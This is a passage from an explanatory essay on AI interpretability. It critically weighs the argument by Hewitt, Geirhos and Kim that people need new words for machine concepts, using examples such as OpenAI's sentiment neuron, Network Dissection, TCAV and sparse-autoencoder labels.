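# Does interpretability need new concepts to describe AI systems?

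## Concepts, words and representations in neural networks

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers until it does well on many examples, but nobody specifies what the finished network should contain. Researchers have to look inside afterwards, and they usually describe what they find in existing words, saying for example that one pattern of numbers represents "sentiment" and another "refusal". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that existing words are inadequate and that people need new ones. Whether they are right depends largely on what we mean by a network "having" a concept, and on what a word adds to a concept.

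### From text to activations

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues write these embeddings as a matrix E with one column per token and d numbers in each column, where d is in the thousands for a large model. Training sets these numbers and they don't change afterwards, so the token "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans.

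What happens next does depend on the sentence. The model passes its lists of numbers through a stack of layers, and in a transformer (the dominant design for language models) each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position on its own. Both parts add their result to the list that was already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out a rescaling step:

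h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the list after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. Each list is an activation, the numbers a network computes at one layer while it processes an input. By the middle layers, the activation at "bank" can differ between the river sentence and the loan sentence, because attention has brought in information from the neighbouring words. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token.

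An embedding is part of the stored model, while an activation exists only for a given input. This is why researchers can add a new token, with a new embedding, without changing the model's behaviour on text that doesn't contain the token.

### Representations and features

A network's activations are lists of numbers, which can be grouped in endless ways. Even a network with only ten possible internal states has 2^10 = 1,024 subsets of those states, and nearly all of them are meaningless. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a pattern in the activations is a representation only if it tracks some regularity across many contexts and plays a part in the network's computation. A pattern that rises and falls with the mood of a text is not a representation by this standard if no later layer uses it.

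The simplest place to look for a representation is a single neuron, meaning one number in the list. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case, a neuron whose value is large at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Raising that value by hand would push the output towards blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated. Researchers have therefore moved from single numbers to directions, which are combinations of numbers in fixed proportions.

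Take an invented network whose activations have only three numbers, and suppose that positive sentiment lies along the direction φ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The sentence "The film was a delight" produces the activation (2, 1, 3), and "The film was a chore" produces (−1, −0.5, 3). To find how much of φ each activation contains, multiply the lists number by number and add up the results:

- delight: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2
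- chore: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0 × 3 = −1

The cheerful sentence scores 2 and the gloomy one −1. The first two numbers together represent sentiment, so no single number is "the sentiment number". The third number is 3 for both sentences, perhaps because both are about a film.

The direction φ is a feature, meaning a component of the activations that researchers treat as a unit. "Positive sentiment" is a label that someone chose after looking at some sentences, and whether it fits is a separate question. The arithmetic would be the same if they had chosen "enthusiasm" or "words used to promote films". Barez and colleagues define a feature partly by its match with a human-interpretable concept. That is convenient for most purposes, but it assumes too much when the dispute is over whether human labels fit, so it is safer to use "feature" for the component alone.

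The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. Its strong version covers every concept, and its weak version only some. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and there are known exceptions. For example, Pierucci and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles, which the models use for calendar-like arithmetic.

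Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. In three dimensions, only three directions can be at right angles to one another. Any fourth direction overlaps with at least one of those three, so whenever the fourth feature is active it changes the score of another. Thousands of dimensions allow a vast number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles, and the disturbance stays small as long as few features are active at once. Superposition would explain why so many neurons look polysemantic. It remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

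### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, a researcher can run a thousand film reviews, each marked favourable or unfavourable, through a model, save the activations, and train a probe to predict each review's mark from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it, or the probe may be detecting something that is merely correlated with favourable reviews. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random marks and see how much worse it does. Probes also need labelled examples, so they can find sentiment only if somebody has thought to look for it.

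A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train without labels to approximate each activation h as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, often several times longer than d. The approximation is h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and z gives the amount of each. The standard training objective is to minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The learned features are unlabelled directions. A person or another language model then labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common.

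Researchers test whether a feature affects a model's output by changing an activation and seeing what happens. In the three-number network, adding 3φ to the activation for "chore" gives (0.8, 1.9, 3), which scores 2, the same as "delight". If the model then writes a glowing review, the direction affects what it writes. Researchers can also remove the feature by subtracting 2φ from the activation for "delight", which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3) and a score of 0. A change in the output would again be good evidence that the feature has an effect, but no change would be weaker evidence that it has none, because the network may hold the same information in a second place.

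None of this requires knowing what a feature means. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation, identifying an internal state so that others can find it again, from interpretation, explaining in terms people understand what that state represents. For example, "feature 4,071 in layer 12" is a good designation but doesn't indicate what the feature represents.

### Having a concept and having a word

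A concept is, roughly, a reusable way of grouping things or telling them apart. "Dog" is a concept, and so is "people who arrive late because of traffic", although there is no single word for the second. Barez and colleagues define the term to include units of information inside a network that have no natural human description.

People can draw a distinction even when their language has no basic words for it, as colour terms show. Russian has two basic words where English has "blue": *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed Russian and English speakers twenty shades running from light to dark. English speakers sorted them into "light blue" and "dark blue" with an average boundary at 8.6 on the twenty-step scale, and the Russian boundary between *goluboy* and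 *siniy* fell at 8.7. In a second task, participants saw three coloured squares and had to say which of the bottom two matched the one on top. The English speakers were right 96.5% of the time. They plainly see the difference between the blues and can describe it when asked, using two-word phrases where Russian speakers use single words.

Winawer and colleagues thought the extra word made a difference. When the shades were close together, Russian speakers picked the match 124 milliseconds faster if the two candidates fell on opposite sides of their boundary, and this advantage disappeared when they had to silently rehearse a string of digits during the task. English speakers had no such advantage. The result became well-known evidence that language affects perception, but it has not held up well. Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing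 colour discrimination*, used fifteen of the same shades with ten times as many trials per pair and found no gain in speed at the Russian boundary. They suspect that the earlier effect came from slow responses to the darkest shades. Their Russian speakers did switch from one category to the other more sharply than the English speakers, at about the same place on the scale. So a dedicated word may sharpen the boundary between two categories, but the English speakers distinguished them without one.

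Similarly, whether a language model's vocabulary has a token for something is a separate question from whether its activations represent that thing. A model can also write fluently about sentiment even if the feature researchers have labelled "sentiment" tracks something slightly different.

### What machines have and what people have

Hewitt and colleagues picture the situation with two overlapping sets, in a diagram that Kim first drew in 2022. M is the set of concepts a machine has, and H is the set of concepts humans have. That makes three regions:

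- M∩H, the overlap. Researchers have found correlates of king safety, an idea every serious chess player knows, inside chess programs.
- H−M, what people have and the machine lacks. A program trained on nothing but chess has no concept of a mortgage.
- M−H, what the machine has and people lack. The candidate that Hewitt and colleagues offer is whatever pattern lay behind the 37th move of the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised expert players.

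The diagram is useful, but it leaves some choices unstated. M is specific to one model, and H depends on which people are counted. A fork, where one chess piece attacks two others at once, is in H because chess players have the concept. H also grows as people learn new concepts. The diagram needs a rule for when two concepts are the same. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would turn out to differ on careful inspection. If every small difference counts, the overlap is empty and M−H contains all of the machine's concepts. The claim that machines have concepts of their own is then true but not very interesting. By that rule, two people hardly share a concept either. The claim becomes interesting only with a standard for how similar two concepts must be to count as the same.

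Papers use these letters differently. Pierucci and colleagues use H for the model representations that people can adequately interpret, so their H is part of M. Their scheme leaves out human concepts that the model lacks.

### Three questions in one

People who ask "Do we need a new vocabulary for AI?" may mean any of three things.

They may be asking whether the machine has concepts that people lack, that is, whether there is anything in M−H. Only work on actual networks can answer this. Finding a feature that nobody can label is not enough, because the feature may play no part in the computation, or the labelers may have missed something ordinary.

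The question may instead be whether people lack a short word for something they can already describe. The Dutch *gezelligheid* has no one-word equivalent in English, but Hewitt and colleagues gloss it in a line as a kind of warmth and cosiness in company. Similarly, a feature might respond to reviews that praise the acting but criticize the plot, a category that has no name but is easy to understand. A new word would save time in these cases without teaching anyone a new idea, so the need for one isn't evidence about whether M−H is empty.

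Finally, they may be asking whether people could express the machine's concept at all. An unfamiliar concept is one that people lack but could learn, while a strictly alien concept is one they could not express or grasp even with effort and good explanations. In practice the term is used more loosely, and Hewitt and colleagues apply "alien" to chess concepts that grandmasters went on to learn. Pierucci and colleagues want to make a stronger claim. They contrast their thesis with cases that do not involve a concept humans are incapable of representing, but their stated thesis is that a model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Humans could still learn such a concept, as they did with the derivative, which nobody had an adequate concept of in 1600 and students now learn at school. Searching what people currently know is enough to show that a concept is missing, but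 to show that it is out of reach, somebody would have to try hard to teach it, fail, and then rule out that the teaching was at fault.

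## The argument that existing words are not enough

In 2022 Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google, gave an invited talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. In her abstract, ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, she set the goal of a language that would let people learn from AI systems and be inspired by them. It would be imperfect, like all languages, but useful. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she expected it to look unlike any human language, and she thought people might need several, such as one for construction work and a different one for writing. The language should reflect the nature of machines and expand what people know.

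As evidence that imperfect communication can help, she described an experiment in which people played cooks in a computer game and took advice from a machine. Flawed advice still helped if it came with a purpose ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce"), but the flaws did more damage when it was a bare instruction ("chop tomatoes"). Because the advice was in ordinary words, the experiment supports imperfect explanations in general but provides little evidence about whether people need a new language.

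Kim's best-known earlier method started from concepts people already have. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, researchers collect pictures of, for example, striped things, run them through an image classifier, and find a direction in its activations that corresponds to stripes. They then test whether the classifier's "zebra" output is sensitive to that direction. Kim told Quanta Magazine (2019) that doctors will find a cancer diagnosis model easier to understand if researchers can show that it takes account of things doctors care about, such as a patient's age or past chemotherapy. Like a probe, though, TCAV can find only concepts that researchers have already thought to look for.

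By the end of 2023, Kim thought the field had gone wrong. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), she said that researchers, herself included, had pretended that M and H were the same. Her main example was the saliency map, which gives each pixel of a picture a number for its influence on the model's output. In 2018, she and her collaborators had found that maps from a trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with random weights. This is a serious problem for saliency maps but weak evidence about concepts, because a method that produces the same picture whether or not the network has learned anything would be bad even if machines and people shared every concept.

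### The argument in four premises

Hewitt and colleagues, Kim among them, presented their paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. It's a position paper, meaning that it mainly argues for a view, and its proposal is more modest than a whole new language. They want neologisms, new words that people can use inside ordinary sentences. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

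1. Machines and people have different concepts.
2. The differences affect what machines do, so anyone who wants to understand or control a machine has to take them into account.
3. Existing words describe the machine's concepts misleadingly, or only at impractical length.
4. New words at a useful level of abstraction would let people refer to these concepts, combine them with other words, and use them to control the machine.

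The conclusion is that interpretability researchers should try to develop such words.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume premise 1. They give examples, such as a machine's notion of high-quality code, but they don't try to prove that it differs from ours. They give premise 2 even less attention. Kim supported it in her 2023 talk by saying that unexpected behaviour is likely to come from M−H, the concepts that only the machine has. For example, if a model's notion of good code includes long comments, a programmer who asks for good code will get long comments and won't know why until they discover the difference. A difference that never changes the output would matter much less.

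Premise 3 combines two complaints with different remedies. People can qualify a misleading word ("sentiment, but blind to sarcasm"), and they can give a short name to something that takes a page to describe accurately.

The proposal also includes using new words to convey human concepts to machines. As a demonstration, the paper teaches a language model a new word for what people mean by a response of a certain length. People already know what length is, so a new word can be useful for control without naming an unfamiliar concept. Success at control therefore supports premise 4 but does not affect premise 1.

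### Words for machinery and words for content

Interpretability researchers already coin many words, mostly for the mechanisms inside models. An induction head, for example, is a part of a transformer's attention that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model to write "Okafor" after the next "Mrs". The term describes an operation without specifying what the text is about. Engineers needed the word "carburettor" for a similar reason, to name a part of a machine. Needing a new word for a part of a model doesn't show that the model has concepts of its own.

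Premise 3 is about words for content, such as "sentiment" or "king safety", which describe what a pattern in the activations represents. If it were about words for machinery, it would be true and uncontroversial, and researchers would already be acting on it.

Some terms name both machinery and content. In "high-low frequency detector," for example, "detector" names the machinery and "high-low frequency" names the content. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. "Frequency" here means how finely a pattern repeats, so the neurons respond when a picture has fine detail on one side and little on the other, such as where the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head meet a blurred background.

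The researchers had not expected to find such neurons. To work out what the neurons were doing, they generated images that activated each one as strongly as possible, looked at the photographs that activated it most, and built artificial patterns in which they could vary the angle and the difference in detail. They also traced the connections and found that each detector combines a group of neurons that respond to fine textures with another group that respond to coarse ones. Its main use in the next layer is to help detect the boundaries of objects. It isn't itself a boundary detector, because it also responds to changes in the level of detail where there is no boundary.

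Most people have never thought about this distinction, and neither "edge" nor "outline" quite fits it. Still, one sentence can explain it, and its name combines words engineers already used. Neuroscientists have named brain cells in a similar way. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found neurons that respond to a fine texture in one part of their visual field and to a fixed, coarser pattern in the other, and called them "bipartite cells".

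So existing words can describe some unexpected features. These cases are fairly easy, though, because they come from early stages of vision, where a researcher can vary a picture systematically and watch the response. It's much harder to know what to vary when a language model is halfway through a legal argument.

### Three problems that new words are meant to ease

Hewitt and colleagues motivate their proposal with three problems that they see again and again in interpretability research.

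The conceptualization difference problem is that machines and people divide up the world into different concepts. As a result, people can neither refer to a machine's concept concisely nor understand it. A new word solves only the first difficulty, as the paper acknowledges. It lets people refer to a concept without understanding it, which a label like "feature 4,071 in layer 12" already does, if less conveniently. To be understood, the concept also has to be within the learner's reach. The paper takes this idea of proximity from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what learners cannot yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. This is a reason to try teaching a chess program's concepts to grandmasters first. It also limits the proposal, because a new word may help people understand an unfamiliar concept but won't help with one that is alien in the strict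 sense.

The abstraction problem is how much detail to include. Researchers can already list every calculation a network performs on an input, but that list doesn't amount to understanding. At the other extreme, it's easy to grasp that the chess program AlphaZero readily gives up pieces for a better position, but this is too vague to be much use for predicting its moves. Successful words tend to fall in between, because a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever come up, and a word that applied to everything would convey nothing. The fairly precise "doomscroll" and the fairly vague "vibe" have both caught on.

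However, people find out whether a word is useful by using it. Many people tried out "doomscroll" and kept it, while they dropped many other new words. A word that a researcher invented last week hasn't been tested this way, and may turn out to be as useless as the word for the chairs. The comparison with language does suggest a good test, which is whether other researchers keep using the word for new cases, but it doesn't show how to find words that will pass.

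The third problem is confirmation bias. Researchers like to find human-like things in networks, and once they find one, a familiar label makes it easy to stop looking. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked sentiment reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks sentiment_M. The M stands for "machine" and is a reminder that sentiment_M probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

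In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL without showing that those parts understood anything or had goals, as Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026) recounts. With a neutral name such as G0034, they would have had to demonstrate this. More recently, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes how researchers borrow words like "thinking" and "introspection" for their everyday associations, then fall back on a technical meaning when those associations become inconvenient. Even the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets models to write out intermediate steps, left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

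New names only partly protect against confirmation bias. Sentiment_M still brings sentiment to mind, and people will probably drop the M in conversation. G0034 misleads nobody, but few people would remember what it stood for. The main protection is a test that could show the label is wrong, and researchers can run that test whatever they call the feature.

Hewitt and colleagues also offer an indirect argument that human labels don't fit. If researchers had already found concepts like safety inside models, they ask, wouldn't the safety teams at AI companies be using those methods instead of, or alongside, collecting better training data? This argument is suggestive at most, because a team might stick to collecting data that way if it were cheaper or more reliable, even if the label "safety" fitted perfectly.

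### Opposing views

The paper considers four opposing views and replies to each. The replies vary in quality.

One objection is that further scaling will close the gap between machine and human concepts. In a few years, language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poems, code and emails, and on this view their concepts have come to overlap more with ours as the models have grown. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap could seem to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but that it will probably widen as they overtake us, as AlphaGo did at Go. They add that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about why.

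This argument is a good reply to the claim that convergence is inevitable, but it doesn't show that concepts will diverge. It relies on the same mistake the optimists make, which is to infer concepts from performance. A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division, yet it has no concepts that its owner lacks. Machines can outperform people by searching further or making fewer errors with familiar concepts. To find out whether concepts converge, researchers have to compare the representations directly.

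**We just need an exhaustive map.** Others think the real problem is a lack of rigour. They argue that researchers could explain all of a model's decisions if they identified every feature, every circuit (a group of connected features that carries out a computation), and what each one does. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this won't scale to ever larger models. They also point out that biologists have mapped all the neural connections of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't meaningfully understand how its nervous system works.

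The comparison with the worm is only partly fair, since a wiring diagram shows connections, whereas the proposed map would also show functions. But somebody has to describe those functions, and if existing words describe them badly, even a complete map will be full of bad labels. This seems to me a stronger reply than the comparison with the worm, though it doesn't make the map a mistake.

One objection is that interpretability doesn't need abstraction, since the purest form of mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a network exactly, summarising as little as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply by asking whether an exact account would describe layers, single neurons, the code, the silicon or the atoms in the silicon. This reply succeeds, because every useful explanation leaves something out. But it supports abstraction in general rather than new words in particular, since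 ordinary words are abstract too. They also complain that mechanistic work only looks for human concepts in machines. The high-low frequency detectors are a counterexample, because researchers found them while examining a network neuron by neuron, and nobody had been looking for them.

One objection is that we already have all the words we need, since people often extend their knowledge by combining old words into longer descriptions. On this view, researchers need better ways to turn machine concepts into such descriptions, not new vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues agree that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, although the description might be long and cumbersome. They reply that communication suffers without concise words, and ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a reason to want new words, but it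 doesn't refute the claim that existing words can express any concept.

### Two theses and the word "house"

The paper therefore supports a strong thesis and a weak one. The strong thesis is that existing words, however people combine them, cannot express some important machine concepts. The weak thesis is that existing words can express these concepts, but so clumsily or misleadingly that new words are worth having. The "can't" in the title suggests the strong thesis, but the concession about long descriptions leaves only the weak one.

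Hewitt later repeated the stronger wording in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the same line of research, where he writes that current human languages are "not up to the challenge". He argues that machine concepts are radically complex because they come from trillions of tokens of text, varied training signals and quirks of architecture. But a concept with a complicated origin can be simple, and a complex one may just take a long time to explain.

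To establish the strong thesis, someone would need to show that a model has strictly alien concepts, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as effectively untranslatable into human terms. The position paper has no such example. Kim's favourite comparison is the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly between people. In her 2023 talk, she said she would have to tell her audience a lot about Korean culture before they truly understood the word. That would be a long explanation in English, as the weak thesis predicts.

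She said of AlphaGo's move 37 that people could perhaps explain it in retrospect, in pages of detail, but that they don't know how to generalise it. A player could have an accurate explanation of one move and still not know when to make another like it. Naming the move wouldn't help either, until somebody knew which other moves the name applied to.

How much does a short word add, then? Suppose that English had no word "house" and people said "a building that people live in". "She painted her house" would become "she painted the building that she lives in", which is clumsy but perfectly clear. The real difficulty starts when descriptions contain other descriptions. Imagine a subject in which explaining a concept takes ten words, and three of the ten are names of simpler concepts, each of which takes ten words to explain in the same way. With names, every explanation is ten words long. Without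 them, each of the three names has to give way to a full description, so the length at level n is

L_n = 7 + 3L_(n−1), with L_1 = 10.

The lengths are 10, 37, 118 and 361 words for the first four levels, and 9,838 words by the seventh. Nobody could follow a conversation like this. School mathematics has a somewhat similar structure, and it would be hopeless to teach calculus without a word for "derivative". So the weak thesis can be a serious claim, because in a subject with many layers of concepts, people may need new words in practice even if they could do without them in principle. New words shorten explanations much less if a machine's concepts form a long, flat list in which each one makes sense without the others.

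Hewitt and colleagues also say that short words are easier to combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". However, phrases combine too, and "a boat that people live in" describes a houseboat well. The meaning of a compound also isn't always clear from its parts. Someone who knows "court" and "house" still has to learn what a courthouse is, because "house" doesn't mean a home there. People would also have to check what a new word for a machine concept meant in each new combination.

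The example offers a better argument for new words than brevity. "A building that people live in" includes a block of flats and excludes a house that has stood empty for a year. English speakers learn "house" largely from examples, and they use it more accurately than they can define it. A new word might likewise let researchers use a distinction before anyone can describe it well. They could still improve the description later, so this doesn't support the strong thesis.

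Despite these benefits, people have to learn each new word, and models can also handle new words poorly. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which replacing a single word with a new near-synonym almost halved machine-translation performance on average. Training the word into the model is meant to avoid that problem, but human readers still have to learn it.

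*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly proposes that new terminology is useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. By this standard, sentiment_M is worth having once somebody can identify texts where it differs from ordinary sentiment and show that the difference affects what the model does.

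## When a human word fits something inside a network

Nobody can show that sentiment_M differs from ordinary sentiment without first saying what it would take for the ordinary word to fit. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions. A part of a network represents a concept if

1. it is active when the network receives instances of the concept, and
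2. removing or changing it takes away or changes the work that the concept does in the network's predictions.

He calls the first condition coactivation and the second functional role. For example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at sums it used to get right.

It's easy to meet one condition without the other. A car's temperature light comes on whenever the engine overheats, but unscrewing the bulb doesn't affect the engine. Conversely, a network without its first layer couldn't add, but it couldn't do anything else either, so nobody would say that the first layer represents addition.

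Freiesleben sets two conditions because people use concepts both to sort things and to carry out tasks. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. But she may add positive numbers correctly and fail with negative ones, so having a concept is a matter of degree, and so is how well a label fits.

Both conditions should be stricter. The first requires only that a neuron be active when the concept is present, so a neuron that was always active would meet it for every concept. The neuron should also be inactive when the concept is absent. The second allows either removing a part or changing it, which are very different tests. Removing a part may not affect the output if other parts carry the same information. A large enough change to almost any part will alter the output, so the output has to change in the way the label predicts.

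Freiesleben doubts that single neurons represent human concepts, but his conditions apply equally to a direction or any other combination of numbers.

### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI's sentiment neuron is a good first test because researchers have examined it in several ways. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on more than 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next character, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network's running summary of the text consisted of 4,096 numbers.

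One of those numbers separated favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The researchers correctly classified 92.30% of a standard set of IMDB film reviews by applying a single cut-off to that number. A classifier that used all 4,096 numbers reached 92.88%. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the result, reported that this one neuron contained "almost all of the sentiment signal".

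The researchers also held the neuron at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote its own reviews, and the tone changed to match. One positive sample began "Best hammock ever!", and a negative one included the phrase "a waste of time and money". The control was imperfect, since some of the negative reviews contained cheerful sentences. Still, the tone changed in the way the label predicts, so the neuron largely met both conditions.

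Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, challenged the claim that the neuron held nearly everything. They trained classifiers on the network's numbers with the neuron, without it, and on the neuron alone:

| Numbers available to the classifier | IMDB reviews | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 92.28% | 91.76% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.77% | 91.87% |
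| The sentiment neuron alone | 91.46% | 88.52% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron made almost no difference. On the short reviews, a classifier using 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better than one using the sentiment neuron alone. So the network holds a lot of information about sentiment outside that neuron.

Freiesleben cites this result as evidence that removing a seemingly meaningful neuron hardly affects a model, but it doesn't quite show that. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron from the list of numbers they gave to a new classifier, not from the language model itself. Their experiment shows that sentiment can be predicted from the other neurons, but not that the model could write a consistently angry review without this one. Testing that would require removing the neuron while the model was writing.

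In another experiment, they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review in the test set. The accuracy of the classifier that used all the final numbers fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about as good as tossing a coin. A person would still recognize a scathing review with "Wonderful" at the end as negative. The problem almost disappeared when the classifier used averages over the whole review. This experiment did not isolate the sentiment neuron, but Radford and colleagues had described that neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. "The mood of the last few words", a label made entirely of existing words, may therefore fit it better than "sentiment".

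### Scoring units against a human list

A single neuron can take months of work, and a network has thousands. *Network Dissection* (2017) automates the first condition for image classifiers. It relies on a collection of pictures called Broden, in which people have marked the regions that show particular colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. For each unit in the network, researchers find the regions where the unit responds most strongly and compare them with the regions that people have marked. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

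IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

Suppose a unit responds strongly to 300 pixels, people have marked 400 pixels as "dog", and 200 pixels are in both regions. The two regions together cover 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 200/500 = 0.4. Researchers calculate this score for every concept in the collection and label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided that score is above 0.04.

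Freiesleben reasonably finds that threshold surprisingly low. Two regions of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared only eight pixels. The best examples he found in the original work reached about 0.3, which is equivalent to two such regions sharing about 46 pixels. In ResNet, the network that did best, only a small fraction of units passed the threshold for any concept, while up to 37 units were matched with "airplane".

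Overlap also doesn't show what a unit does in the network. Freiesleben reports that when researchers removed units in a follow-up study, the network got about 8% worse on average at recognising the affected class of object, and 50% worse in one extreme case. He takes the small average as evidence that the units don't represent the concepts. However, if 37 units help detect aeroplanes, losing one of them should make little difference. Removing all 37 would be a much better test. Freiesleben expects that even this would do little harm, but that is only a prediction.

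TCAV, Kim's earlier method, comes closer to testing functional role. To find the direction for stripes, researchers train a classifier to separate the activations for striped and unstriped pictures with a flat boundary. The concept direction v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

To measure sensitivity, they take the activation h for a picture of a zebra and move it a tiny distance ε along v. If s is the network's score for "zebra", the sensitivity is

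[s(h + εv) − s(h)] / ε

A positive value means that more "stripes" would raise the network's zebra score. If the value is positive for 85 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.85. An arbitrary direction would also raise the zebra score for some pictures, so researchers need to compare the TCAV score with those of directions built from random pictures.

Freiesleben writes that researchers have used the method to find that one image classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. But the direction captures whatever the example pictures have in common, which may not be what the researcher had in mind. If basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, a direction labelled "basketball" may represent the colour orange instead.

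Both methods start from human categories, which limits what they can find. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that is missing from Broden. A low score could therefore mean that Broden lacks the right concept, that people have no concept for what the unit tracks, or that the unit tracks nothing in particular. The high-low frequency detectors would probably have scored badly too, unless someone had labeled the places where fine detail meets coarse.

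*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes an extension that combines the listed concepts with logical operators to form labels such as "blue and not sky". This allows many more labels, but all are built from the same list.

TCAV is more flexible, because a user can add a concept at any time by supplying examples. The concept doesn't need a name, as long as somebody has noticed it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, left the automatic discovery of concepts to future work.

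### How a label can look better than it is

Sparse autoencoders avoid a fixed list, but a label chosen from a feature's strongest activations can mislead, as an invented example shows. A researcher has 10,000 passages, of which 200 are about coffee. A feature fires on 250 passages, meaning that its activation is above some cut-off, and 150 of these are about coffee:

| | About coffee | Not about coffee | Total |
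|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Feature doesn't fire | 50 | 9,700 | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of firings that fit the label, here 150/250 = 60%. Recall is the share of coffee passages that the feature fires on, here 150/200 = 75%. The label is wrong for 40% of firings, but the feature is clearly related to coffee, because 250 passages chosen at random would include only about five of the 200 coffee passages.

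Suppose the 20 strongest activations all come from passages about coffee. A labeller who sees only those 20 passages will confidently write "coffee". If the cut-off were high enough to leave just these 20, precision would be 100% and recall would be 10%. The same feature can therefore look like a perfect coffee detector or a mediocre one, depending on where the researcher sets the cut-off. The network may well use the weaker activations too, so researchers can't ignore them.

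Overall accuracy also hides the problem. The label "coffee" gives the right answer for 9,850 of the 10,000 passages, or 98.5%, but a feature that never fired would score 98%.

The 100 passages that don't fit are the most useful to read. If 90 of them are about tea, "coffee or tea" has a precision of 240/250 = 96%, and the researcher has found a better label. If they seem to have nothing in common, the next step is much less obvious.

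### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found real labels that go wrong in this way. Anthropic's researchers had used sparse autoencoders to extract features from its model Claude 3.0 Sonnet, and reported that many were interpretable and could steer the model. To see whether these well-known results would hold up outside the company, Ronge and colleagues tried to repeat them with a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and public autoencoders that provide about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the features' labels. As a working hypothesis they adopted Freiesleben's two conditions, so they checked both when a feature fired and what happened when they turned it up or down.

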